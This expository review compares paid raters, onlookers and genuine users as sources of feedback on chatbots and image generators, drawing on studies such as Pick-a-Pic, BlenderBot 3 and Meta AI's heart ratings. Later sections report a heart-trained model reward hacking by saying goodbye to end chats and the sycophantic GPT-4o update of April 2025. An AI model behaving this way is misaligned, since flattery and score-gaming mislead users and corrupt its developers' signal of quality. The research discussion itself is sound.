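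### Paid and unpaid writers on the same task

In a small study, *Service registration chatbot*, Molteni, Singh and colleagues (2020) asked MTurk workers and volunteers to reword the same stiff, machine-generated dialogues about signing up for SiirtoSoitto. The volunteers were users of this free service, which warns drivers in Helsinki about roadworks and imminent towing. The researchers discarded roughly 25% of the MTurk submissions for not following the instructions, but only 10% of the volunteers misunderstood the task and produced unusable work.

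In the remaining text, the paid workers' wording was less varied. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.104 for the paid workers and 0.161 for the volunteers. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the ratio falls as a text gets longer and common words recur, and the paid workers had written about 50% more. Multiplying each ratio by the group's total word count gives roughly 800 different words for both groups, but the volunteers reached that number in a third less text. The volunteers' wording was also richer in 270 of 425 turns, on a measure that gives more weight to rare phrases.

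Twenty people then rated the dialogues and found no significant difference in clarity, naturalness, grammar or directness. The paid workers scored slightly higher on clarity. Checking whether each sentence was clear would therefore have missed the narrower range of language, which matters because a chatbot has to understand many ways of saying the same thing.

The volunteers weren't trying to register for anything while they reworded these sentences, so this study provides little evidence about the effect of having a goal. Their advantage may have come from knowing the service or from being the sort of people who volunteer.

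### Questions nobody needed answered

Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how well a study's findings carry over to natural situations. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied the term to datasets for building systems people could talk to. They criticised datasets with computer-generated language, invented games, participants who would never use the product, scripts that influenced participants' wording, and interfaces that allowed only one question.

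Questions about pictures show how paid participants and real users can differ. VQA, a 2015 dataset inspired partly by the aim of helping visually impaired people, contained more than 750,000 questions. But the questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people about photos they had taken themselves. These questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and about 21% required reading text in the picture. Many were unanswerable because the photo was blurred or missed the object. Models of the time did badly on the VizWiz questions, particularly those that involved reading.

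The sighted workers didn't need the answers to their questions, but they also had a strange assignment, so VQA doesn't isolate the effect of either. For SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, crowdworkers wrote questions with the articles in front of them, and de Vries and colleagues doubt that these resemble the questions of people who want to find something out.

Scripts cause a more visible distortion. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotel and restaurant bookings, one participant was given a prompt about a restaurant that "should serve chinese food and should be in the south" and typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." De Vries and colleagues point out that most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also limited participants to planned changes of mind, whereas genuine users change their minds in ways that a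 script's author doesn't anticipate. If a hotel had no rooms for three nights, the script had the participant try two, and nobody reconsidered a restaurant after looking at the train times.

### Prompts to current chatbots

No published study seems to directly compare paid participants' prompts to today's chatbots with those of genuine users, though researchers do have large collections of real conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gathered a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that the prompts were more diverse than those in the other chat datasets they compared. The people in WildChat agreed to let researchers publish their conversations in exchange for free access, so they may not represent ChatGPT's users in general.

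Some of these requests would be unlikely in a paid study with set tasks. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) analysed a larger version of WildChat and found that 10.8% of the English prompts it classified were requests for stories, and that 43.5% of these story requests were explicit. Public users also send many low-quality messages. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers reviewed conversations with Facebook's chatbot and judged 31% of the public's messages to be bad.

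Prompts from real logs can also be much longer than the ones researchers use for testing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two benchmarks. The 80 prompts in MT-Bench average 92 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 1,024 prompts in WildBench, which come from real conversations, average 499. A language model also rated the WildBench prompts as more complex. But both sets are curated and neither consists of paid participants' prompts, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the effect of pay.

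Genuine users' prompts have their own bias, because people adapt to what a system can do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI asked paid raters to write some of the first training prompts for InstructGPT because customers of the older GPT-3 models seldom sent the plain instructions that OpenAI wanted the new model to handle. The raters invented tasks, wrote instructions with worked examples, and based other prompts on the uses people had described when joining OpenAI's waiting list.

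Of the conversations that participants reported for *MonitrLLM* (2026), 61.5% included at least one follow-up prompt, as did 80% of those about coding. Participants said that 30% of the conversations with follow-ups had failed, compared with 12% of those without. This fits the idea that people with a purpose keep trying when the first answer is poor, although harder tasks would also produce both more follow-ups and more failures.

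Most research on how people interact with AI still uses narrow, predefined tasks, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Two recent projects tested whether language models can convincingly imitate users, and both compared the models with people who had been assigned tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 "real humans" who worked through the tasks of an existing benchmark. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited most of its participants through Prolific and asked them to complete every request in their instructions. A simulator could match these participants perfectly and still be more patient than a genuine user, or quicker to accept a wrong result.

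## Judging an answer to someone else's request

A paid rater might pick the wrong draft of the boiler email because they didn't care enough to read both. But a rater who read both closely could still pick the wrong one, because they had no way of knowing that the tenant was typing on a phone and had already sent the landlord two long letters. Indifference and ignorance can lead to the same wrong label, but they need different remedies. Higher pay or stricter checks may persuade a rater to read more carefully, but the rater still won't know about the phone or the letters.

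Comparisons between crowdworkers and genuine users often mix these causes, because the two groups differ both in why they judge and in what they know. It helps to classify ratings by who made the request. A first-party rating comes from the person who made it, and a third-party rating comes from someone else. A crowdworker who chats with a bot and then scores the chat gives a first-party rating, despite being paid.

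### People making pictures for themselves

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that recorded the choices of people generating images for themselves. The researchers found these people through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user typed a prompt, such as a request for a panda dressed as a mad scientist, and the app showed two computer-generated images. The user picked one or declared a tie. After a pick, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. Each pick was therefore useful to the person making it.

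The researchers had also tried showing four images, and showing two without allowing ties. Showing two and allowing ties kept users more engaged and produced higher inter-rater agreement. By the time of the main experiments, the training data contained 583,747 choices from 4,375 users.

Kirstain and colleagues preferred these users to crowdworkers for reasons that match the two causes. They argue that crowdworkers lack the motivation to invent creative prompts and do not share the prompt writer's intent, which a judge needs to tell which image fits the prompt better. Crowdworkers did rate the images for ImageReward, a similar dataset. They worked from written criteria for a good image because they had no wishes of their own to go by.

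To test how well other people could match a user's choice, the researchers set aside 500 prompts from 500 different users, with one pair of images for each. Human annotators matched the user's choice with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for a random baseline and 70.5% for PickScore, a model the researchers had trained on the users' choices.

The random baseline is above 50% because of how the researchers scored ties. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's label, half a point if only one of the two was a tie, and nothing otherwise. Guessing at random without ever saying "tie" scores 50% on average, while always saying "tie" scores 50% plus half the share of real ties, because it earns a full point for each real tie and half a point for every other pair. The paper doesn't explain the 56.8% baseline, but a guesser who always said "tie" would get that score if users had declared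 ties on about 14% of pairs. The annotators scored 11.2 percentage points above the baseline, about a quarter of the 43.2 available.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, by which they mean better than a person who doesn't know the user's context, idea or motivation. Even that claim is shaky, because PickScore's lead over the annotators was 12 or 13 points on 500 pairs, which could be due to chance. The researchers also tuned how readily PickScore answered "tie" to suit the scoring rule, and the annotators had no such help.

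The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers, so they had little reason to rush and some reason to help. Their errors are therefore evidence that they lacked context about what the user had in mind, which better-paid strangers would also have lacked, rather than evidence of how pay affects raters.

Missing context probably doesn't explain every error, however. PickScore received only the prompt and the images, so it had no information about what a particular user had in mind either. But it had learned from other choices what this group of users tended to like. The annotators may have lacked that knowledge, or had different tastes. Some of the users' own choices were careless, which also limited how well anyone could predict them.

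### Onlookers and chatbot users

Facebook's researchers made a similar comparison using conversations from the public website for *BlenderBot 3*. They took messages that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and asked three crowdworkers whether they liked each one. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

Those percentages depend heavily on how the researchers combined the three crowdworkers' answers. They counted a message as disliked if any of the three disliked it, and as liked only if all three liked it, which makes it easy to match a user's dislike. If the three had judged independently, each would have matched only about 41% of users' dislikes for the group to match 79%. Their judgements were probably related, so the true figure for one worker may be higher, but the published results don't include enough detail to calculate it. The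 same calculation for likes suggests that a single worker would have agreed with about 89% of them. A lone crowdworker may therefore have missed many of the failures that users noticed.

The crowdworkers also gave different reasons than users did for disliking messages. They called 73% of the messages they disliked off topic and 27% nonsensical or incorrect. Among all the dislikes from users of the same model, the shares were about 47% and 40%. Users may have been better at spotting a wrong answer to their own question, though the two sets of messages weren't identical. The researchers suspected that some of the disagreement came from users who gave deliberately misleading feedback. Like the Pick-a-Pic test, this comparison can't show how much of the rest came from missing context, and here the crowdworkers' lack of interest could also have been a cause.

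Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, came closer to isolating the effect of being an onlooker, because both groups of raters were paid. They started with 1,920 existing conversations between crowdworkers and four chatbots designed to show empathy. The crowdworkers had role-played an emotional situation, then rated the conversation. Svikhnushina and Pu recruited new crowdworkers through MTurk to read the same conversations and rate them on the same scales, with three raters for each task.

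The correlation between the two sets of scores for single conversations was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. The onlookers barely agreed with one another either, with agreement ranging from 0.05 on politeness to 0.11 on overall quality, where 0 is chance. Only the scores from the people who had chatted differed clearly between happy and sad situations.

Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 rate the transcripts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the people who had chatted. GPT-4 had only read the conversations too, so the transcripts must have contained information about the participants' ratings that the human onlookers didn't use, perhaps because they were inattentive or interpreted the scales differently. The researchers had already rejected a quarter of the onlookers' submissions, partly for suspiciously fast or contradictory answers. Carelessness, rather than missing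 context, may therefore explain some of the gap between the onlookers' ratings and the participants'. However, the participants were role-playing and had no real problem to solve, so the study may understate what an onlooker misses when a genuine user has one.

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) describes a small case study in which lack of effort is a less likely explanation for low agreement. The study used conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots and owners of Amazon's voice assistant talk to them and rate them. One of the paper's authors, who had more than three years of research experience in the field, rated 100 of these conversations on the same five-point scale as the users. Agreement between the author and the users was 0.13, rising to 0.22 when the researchers grouped the ratings into low (1–2) and high (3–5).

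That second figure means the expert and the users agreed on about 60% of conversations, compared with the 49% or so expected by chance given how often each gave high or low ratings. The expert was stricter, giving the top score to three conversations, while users gave it to 20. This is only one person's judgement, and a strict researcher may apply different standards from someone chatting at home. But it shows that interest and expertise aren't enough to reproduce a user's rating.

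### What the user says next

A user's next message can give an onlooker some of the missing context. Suppose someone asks for a light but thought-provoking film, and the system suggests *The Matrix*. An onlooker might find this reasonable until the user replies that they wanted something by Christopher Nolan.

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested the effect of such replies on ratings, using 100 exchanges about film recommendations. Some crowdworkers saw only the request and the system's answer, while others also saw the user's next message. Three workers rated each answer from 0 to 100.

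The median usefulness score was 70 among workers who couldn't see the user's next message and 56 among those who could. Workers who couldn't see it rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, because they had little else to go on. Those who could see it marked an answer down if, for example, the message showed that the user had already watched the film. Their usefulness scores also correlated more closely with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction (0.66, compared with 0.55 for the other group). The experts were onlookers too, so this doesn't prove that the workers came closer to what the users themselves would have said. But motivation can't easily explain the difference in scores, since both groups did the same kind of work for the same pay.

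Seeing the next message didn't increase overall agreement among the workers, although it had among the researchers in the small test by Eskenazi and colleagues. The workers' agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.56 on usefulness and from 0.70 to 0.57 on relevance. Siro and colleagues point to about 20 answers for each quality on which workers had disagreed widely and then came closer together, often because the original request was vague or complicated. Some of those answers would probably have looked less divisive with any new set of raters, because Siro's team had picked them for unusually high disagreement. The lack of extra agreement doesn't make the message useless, because raters who share the same wrong guess about what a user wants will also agree with one another.

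### Errors that a judge overlooks

Users' complaints can also reveal errors unrelated to personal taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a language model acting as judge can recognise the answer that resolves a complaint it hasn't seen. The results therefore apply to human raters only by analogy.

The researchers took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, maths and logic, along with good answers to them. They had a model plant four kinds of error in the answers. In one example, it removed a condition from a database command, so the command would delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. This produced 2,000 faulty answers, each with a simulated complaint that explained how to fix it. The researchers also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

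A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A judge model that could see the complaint decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, the judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't.

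| Source of the complaint and size of the revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Simulated, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The paper also gives slightly different repair rates for the smaller model on simulated complaints, 49.2% and 80.8%, but the gain is more than 30 points in both sets of figures. Even a simulated complaint that only said the answer was wrong helped both models a little.

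The judge could declare a tie, and ties counted as misses, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than flipping a coin. The results for real complaints are less reliable. When a person checked whether revisions had fixed the problem, their agreement with the model was 0.81 for the simulated complaints but only 0.24 for the real ones. The title overstates the result, because the judge picked the fixed answer more often than not in three of the four settings.

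The judge did much better when the two answers differed only by one planted error, choosing the original at least 96.6% of the time. It struggled when the revisions differed in many ways at once, and the researchers found evidence that it favoured changes in style. They didn't collect human judgements of these pairs, having concluded from a small trial that the task was too hard for people because the answers were long and required expertise in many subjects. This is a reason to doubt that even well-paid raters would have found the errors more easily.

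These were also the easier cases for an onlooker, because the researchers had a model filter out real complaints that wouldn't apply to other users, which removed about half of them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, no onlooker could have known that from the request.

### Correct rankings from unreliable judgements

Some results from the Alexa Prize seem to contradict all this. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that more than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges in the first competition. Their ranking of the 15 chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary users' ranking, although their ratings were 20% lower on average.

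But the employees held their own conversations with the chatbots, which the system assigned to them at random, as it did for the public. The result shows that people with different reasons for taking part can rank chatbots similarly when both groups use them, though not that someone can tell from reading another person's conversation how satisfied that person was.

*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018), a second report on the competition, found the same correlation of 0.93 between ratings from ordinary users and ratings from more than 2,000 recruited Alexa users, who rated their own conversations for engagement. But it also describes agreement between users as "quite low", without giving a number. One user might give a chatbot five stars for being funny, while another might find it ignorant. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator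 Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) describes the finding as low agreement between employees and users, but the 2018 report mentions only users.

High agreement about chatbots is compatible with low agreement about conversations, because averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. Suppose users like 60% of chatbot A's answers and 50% of chatbot B's. An onlooker matches the user's verdict 65% of the time, whether the user liked the answer or not. The onlooker will then approve of

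A: 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

B: 0.50 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 50%

The onlooker misjudges 35% of the answers, which shrinks the gap between the chatbots from 10 points to 3, but A still scores higher. With 100 answers from each chatbot, onlookers would rank A first only about two times in three, because chance would often outweigh so small a gap. With 10,000 answers from each, they would rank A first almost every time.

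This works only if onlookers make the same kinds of mistakes about every chatbot. Suppose users also like 50% of chatbot C's answers, but C writes so confidently that onlookers approve of 80% of the answers users like and 50% of the others. Onlookers will then approve of 65% of C's answers and, no matter how many they rate, will rank C above A, even though users like A better.

The language-model judge in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a mistake of this kind. Across all the planted errors, it preferred the larger model's revision made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one made with the complaint in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of those preferences may have been reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error. But anyone relying on the judge would have concluded that the complaints made the answers worse, when they had helped the model fix more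 errors.

Finch and colleagues compared human ratings of 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. The students who had chatted rated their own conversations, and other students, crowdworkers and three chatbot developers rated many of the same ones from transcripts. Agreement between the groups on single conversations was low, at 0.23 for overall quality between the crowdworkers and the students who had chatted. But when the researchers used the five-point ratings to measure differences between the chatbots, all the groups except the developers gave similar results.

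Crowdworkers' agreement with one another on overall quality was only 0.29, not much higher than their 0.23 agreement with the students. So most of the disagreement may have come from differences between individuals, which would remain even if everyone had taken part in the conversation. The two groups of non-expert onlookers gave the most similar comparisons of the chatbots on self-contradiction. Finch and colleagues suggest that people outside a conversation may judge such matters more objectively because their feelings about the conversation don't interfere.

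The comparisons were less stable when raters chose the better of two conversations instead of scoring each one, although the researchers also had fewer of these choices. That is a reason for caution about preference pairs, which require the same kind of choice. Shared mistakes do more harm to a reward model than random ones, and raters who don't know what a user needed are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they all have to rely on what they can see, such as length, polish or a confident tone.

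## What voluntary users' feedback leaves out or distorts

A tenant who asks a chatbot for an email about a boiler knows what they want, so nobody has to guess on their behalf. That is the main reason to learn from genuine users instead of paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use its chatbot. But developers see only the judgements that users choose to record, and users may click a feedback button for reasons that have little to do with how good the answer was.

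### Who clicks

Most answers never get a rating. On Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, about one message in a thousand receives a heart, which users add by pressing and holding the message and choosing the emoji. Feedback was more common on the public website for BlenderBot 3, where 31% of users gave feedback, on about 4% of the chatbot's messages (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*).

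A low response rate does little harm by itself. If a random 1% of users clicked honestly, a busy service would soon have enough clicks to measure satisfaction accurately. The trouble starts when people's willingness to click depends on the model. In this invented example, 10,000 people use each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of satisfied users who click | 1% | 3% |
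| Thumbs-up | 80 | 210 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of dissatisfied users who click | 3% | 3% |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 90 |
| Positive share of all clicks | 57% | 70% |

Model A satisfies more people, but B looks 13 points better in the feedback. B's satisfied users might click more often because B is funnier, for example. Counting only thumbs-up makes the error worse. Counting only thumbs-down would rank the models correctly here, but only because dissatisfied users of both models click at the same rate. The developer can't check that from the clicks, because users who don't click leave no record of whether they were satisfied.

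Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta AI come disproportionately from recommendations, personal writing and chats in which people bond with the AI, and that users often give them at the end of a conversation. Someone who learns the right boiler pressure and closes the app leaves no feedback. In Meta's training data, the researchers labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, so they treated that silence as the opposite of a heart.

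The people who give hearts may be unusual too. New users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The researchers take this as evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. But people who are enthusiastic about chatbots in general may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case hearts would over-represent enthusiasts.

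The way users give feedback also affects how favourable it is. BlenderBot's users gave about as many likes as dislikes. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched a million written conversations for comments on the model's answers and found about 15 times as much criticism as praise. They point out that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it is less useful. A developer could therefore get very different impressions of the same model from hearts, thumbs and written replies.

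### Users who play with or attack the system

BlenderBot 3x learned partly from the public's conversations with its predecessor, BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 of these conversations, from August to November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 30% of users fell into this group. They call the split "relatively arbitrary", but crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages to be good in ordinary conversations and only 46% in adversarial ones.

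The adversarial users' feedback was better than the messages they wrote. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the chatbot messages these users had liked, compared with 92% of those liked in ordinary conversations. But they also approved of most messages that had received no feedback, 77% in adversarial conversations and 85% in ordinary ones. Liked messages were therefore approved more often by about 4 percentage points in adversarial conversations and 7 in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the adversarial group's feedback was probably genuine.

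To remove unreliable users, the researchers trained a model on part of the feedback and had it predict the rest. They then dropped feedback from users whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the accuracy of their reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with only about a quarter as many labels.

The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because the test used only messages on which three annotators had agreed. If a user was right about their own request but all three annotators disagreed, a model that agreed with the user would be marked wrong. The filter has a similar weakness, since it can't distinguish trolls from honest people with unusual tastes.

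Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, criticise Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of choices by people generating pictures for themselves, for not controlling who took part. They say that anonymity makes it harder to control quality and look for bias. They also found that 4.7% of the different prompts each appeared more than 50 times and together accounted for 34.9% of the dataset's instances. Given the size of the dataset, that is roughly 1,800 prompts with an average of more than 100 choices each.

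The repetition may not have come from play or abuse. Pick-a-Pic kept offering new images until the user changed the prompt, so one absorbed user could have made dozens of honest choices for the same panda prompt. Wu and colleagues were also presenting a rival dataset. But even honest repetition gives a small set of prompts a large influence on any model trained on the data.

Some users praise chatbots for behaving badly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both collections of conversations studied. The researchers read the conversations and found users praising a model for not refusing an improper request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of these too. Users also seldom give hearts to refusals, so Meta's reward model sometimes gave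 low scores to justified ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped.

### Training on hearts

Even sincere users can reward something other than a good answer. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how likely users were to give a message a heart, using a million messages, a tenth of which had one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

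The reward model predicted hearts well but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers considered it useful only for improving tone or style.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI's users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
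|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can give several hearts.

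The helpfulness scores come from a second reward model, trained on paid annotators' choices. Han and colleagues describe the largest drop in these scores as 16%. But only the gap between scores matters on the Bradley-Terry scale, and this gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. So by the annotators' standards, training the model to earn hearts made its answers somewhat worse. The rate of safety violations also rose slightly, from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both heart-trained versions.

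The new answers were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Training on hearts also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Both heart-trained versions therefore learned to wrap up conversations, and asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

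In one case, a heart-trained model responded to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues say that such behaviour puts a hard limit on how far they can train a model to earn hearts.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and began withdrawing the update three days later.

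OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a more complicated account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

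This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It also didn't say whether the primary signal came from paid raters, so the episode doesn't show that paid raters are better at resisting flattery.

Users' approval misled OpenAI during testing as well. In the trial before the release, the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

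If people enjoy agreeable answers, that preference affects both the training and the test. But OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the release, when it decided that the update wasn't working. A short trial with few users may have been too small to reveal the problem. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block future releases over problems with behaviour even when users' ratings looked good.

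### Preferring a plan and benefiting from it

Users can also be wrong about what will help them. The tenant may choose draft B because it sounds firm, and then find that the landlord ignores it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested for this kind of mistake with a website called Planorama. They gave 126 people maths and trivia questions and step-by-step plans, written by language models, for solving them. These people weren't genuine users, since they received course credit or $1 a question, and the 12 most accurate and fastest earned an extra $50.

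For each question, a participant saw two plans and picked the one they expected to be more helpful. Planorama then assigned them one of the two at random and gave them three minutes to answer the question with a calculator or web search. The researchers collected 5,584 preferences and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. They judged which plan helped more by how accurately and quickly people answered the question with it, adjusting for differences in participants' skill.

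The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. With about 150 questions of each kind, both results could be due to chance. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so some of the "more helpful" labels are probably wrong, which would pull even a perfect judge's score towards 50%.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether individuals were choosing the plans that suited them personally. Participants were generally about as fast and accurate with plans they had rejected as with plans they had preferred.

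One trivia question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. Most participants preferred a plan to look for his biggest box office hit over a plan to look for his major films. The preferred plan led five people to the page for *John Carter*, which was the wrong film, and only 67% of those who used it answered correctly, compared with all of those who used the other plan. The preferred plan's wording may have been more engaging, and its flaw was hard to notice without running the search. Across all the questions, people tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. Shorter plans did help with trivia, but the number of steps had no clear effect on how well a maths plan worked.

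Participants gave their preferences before trying either plan. A genuine user who clicks thumbs-up straight after reading an answer hasn't tried the advice either, while one who comes back after using it to fix a boiler knows much more. Feedback buttons record many of these immediate ratings, and users have little reason to return and rate an answer after trying it.

### Learning from what users write

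Replies in a conversation can be more informative than clicks because users may explain what went wrong. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations and found explicit feedback in 77 of them, including praise, corrections and repeated requests. They then used a language model to search a much larger collection, which produced 173,859 examples.

When the researchers compared the search with their own reading, only 43% of the passages it had marked as feedback actually were feedback, and it had missed 42% of the real feedback. Even so, training on about 8,400 examples of answers that users had apparently praised seemed to improve the models. A human judge preferred the trained models to the original ones in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Adding some of the criticised answers as examples of what to avoid brought the largest model's win rate to 79%, with GPT-4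 as the judge.

But the original models had only learned to predict text, so almost any training on conversations would have made them better at chatting. The researchers tested this by training the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen conversations. GPT-4 rated that version better than the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers alone. Users' praise therefore accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

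*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised so that they addressed the criticism, then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. As their main comparison, they trained the same models on the stronger model's new answers to requests from randomly chosen conversations.

On MT-Bench, the set of 80 short questions, the models trained on users' criticism scored higher in three of four settings. On the longer and more complex requests in WildBench, they scored lower in all four. One model, Vicuna, scored lower on WildBench than it had before the training. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench's requests. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

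The feedback was more useful for understanding users. The researchers found that refusals made up less than 3% of the model's responses and were no more common among criticised answers than among others, so most complaints were about poor answers. A complaint such as "label the y-axis" can also help a model fix that chart, as the later study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found for other complaints. It is harder to tell whether the model should label every future chart.

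### What Arena's voters gain and what they can check

Many of the volunteers who vote on Arena, the public comparison site, don't fit the description of a genuine user. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes the site's users as people who come to evaluate models. The researchers found that Arena conversations were shorter than those in WildChat, which they consider closer to people's real needs, and had more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

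Voters can get a free answer, satisfy their curiosity about new models or enjoy influencing a public ranking. A person who needs the answer has a reason to read both answers carefully, but someone who typed a riddle to see which model fails gains little from a careful vote and faces no penalty for voting for the wrong one.

Voters know what they meant by their own requests, which an onlooker doesn't. They can also choose questions whose answers they can check. A programmer can run both pieces of code, and someone who already knows the answer to a riddle can spot a wrong answer immediately. But a voter who asks about an unfamiliar illness would have to look up the facts, and may instead vote for the answer that sounds more convincing. Because the site hides the models' names, voters can't just pick a favourite company, although some may recognise a model's style.

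A high rank on Arena is good evidence that volunteers like a model's answers to the questions they ask there. It is weaker evidence that the answers would help in practice, for example in getting a tenant's boiler repaired, because voters rarely face the consequences of the answer they chose.

### Where paid raters do better

A task creator can decide what paid raters look at. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 6,207 BlenderBot messages that users had given no feedback on, and the crowdworkers called 82.5% of them good. Clicks alone couldn't have provided this information, which suggests that treating silence as disapproval would have been a mistake on that site. A task creator can also have raters judge rare but serious failures. BlenderBot's users marked only about one message in a thousand as inappropriate, but Meta could hire annotators to judge its later models' answers to a set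 of deliberately harmful requests.

Pay can also buy time to verify an answer. In the Planorama study, which cost about $4,000 in total, participants spent up to three minutes testing each plan. That is how the researchers discovered that the plans people liked often weren't the ones that helped. Few volunteers would have worked through dozens of questions with plans they hadn't chosen. But pay alone doesn't guarantee checking, so the task creator has to require it.

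Researchers who assign users' requests to paid raters may change those requests first. Wu and colleagues took many of their image prompts from real users, but had ChatGPT rewrite them because they were full of artists' names and contradictory styles that might confuse raters. A request for the goddess Isis that named two artists and specified a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting became a single sentence about a regal Isis. This gave the paid raters a clear request to judge, but it no longer quite matched what the user had asked for.

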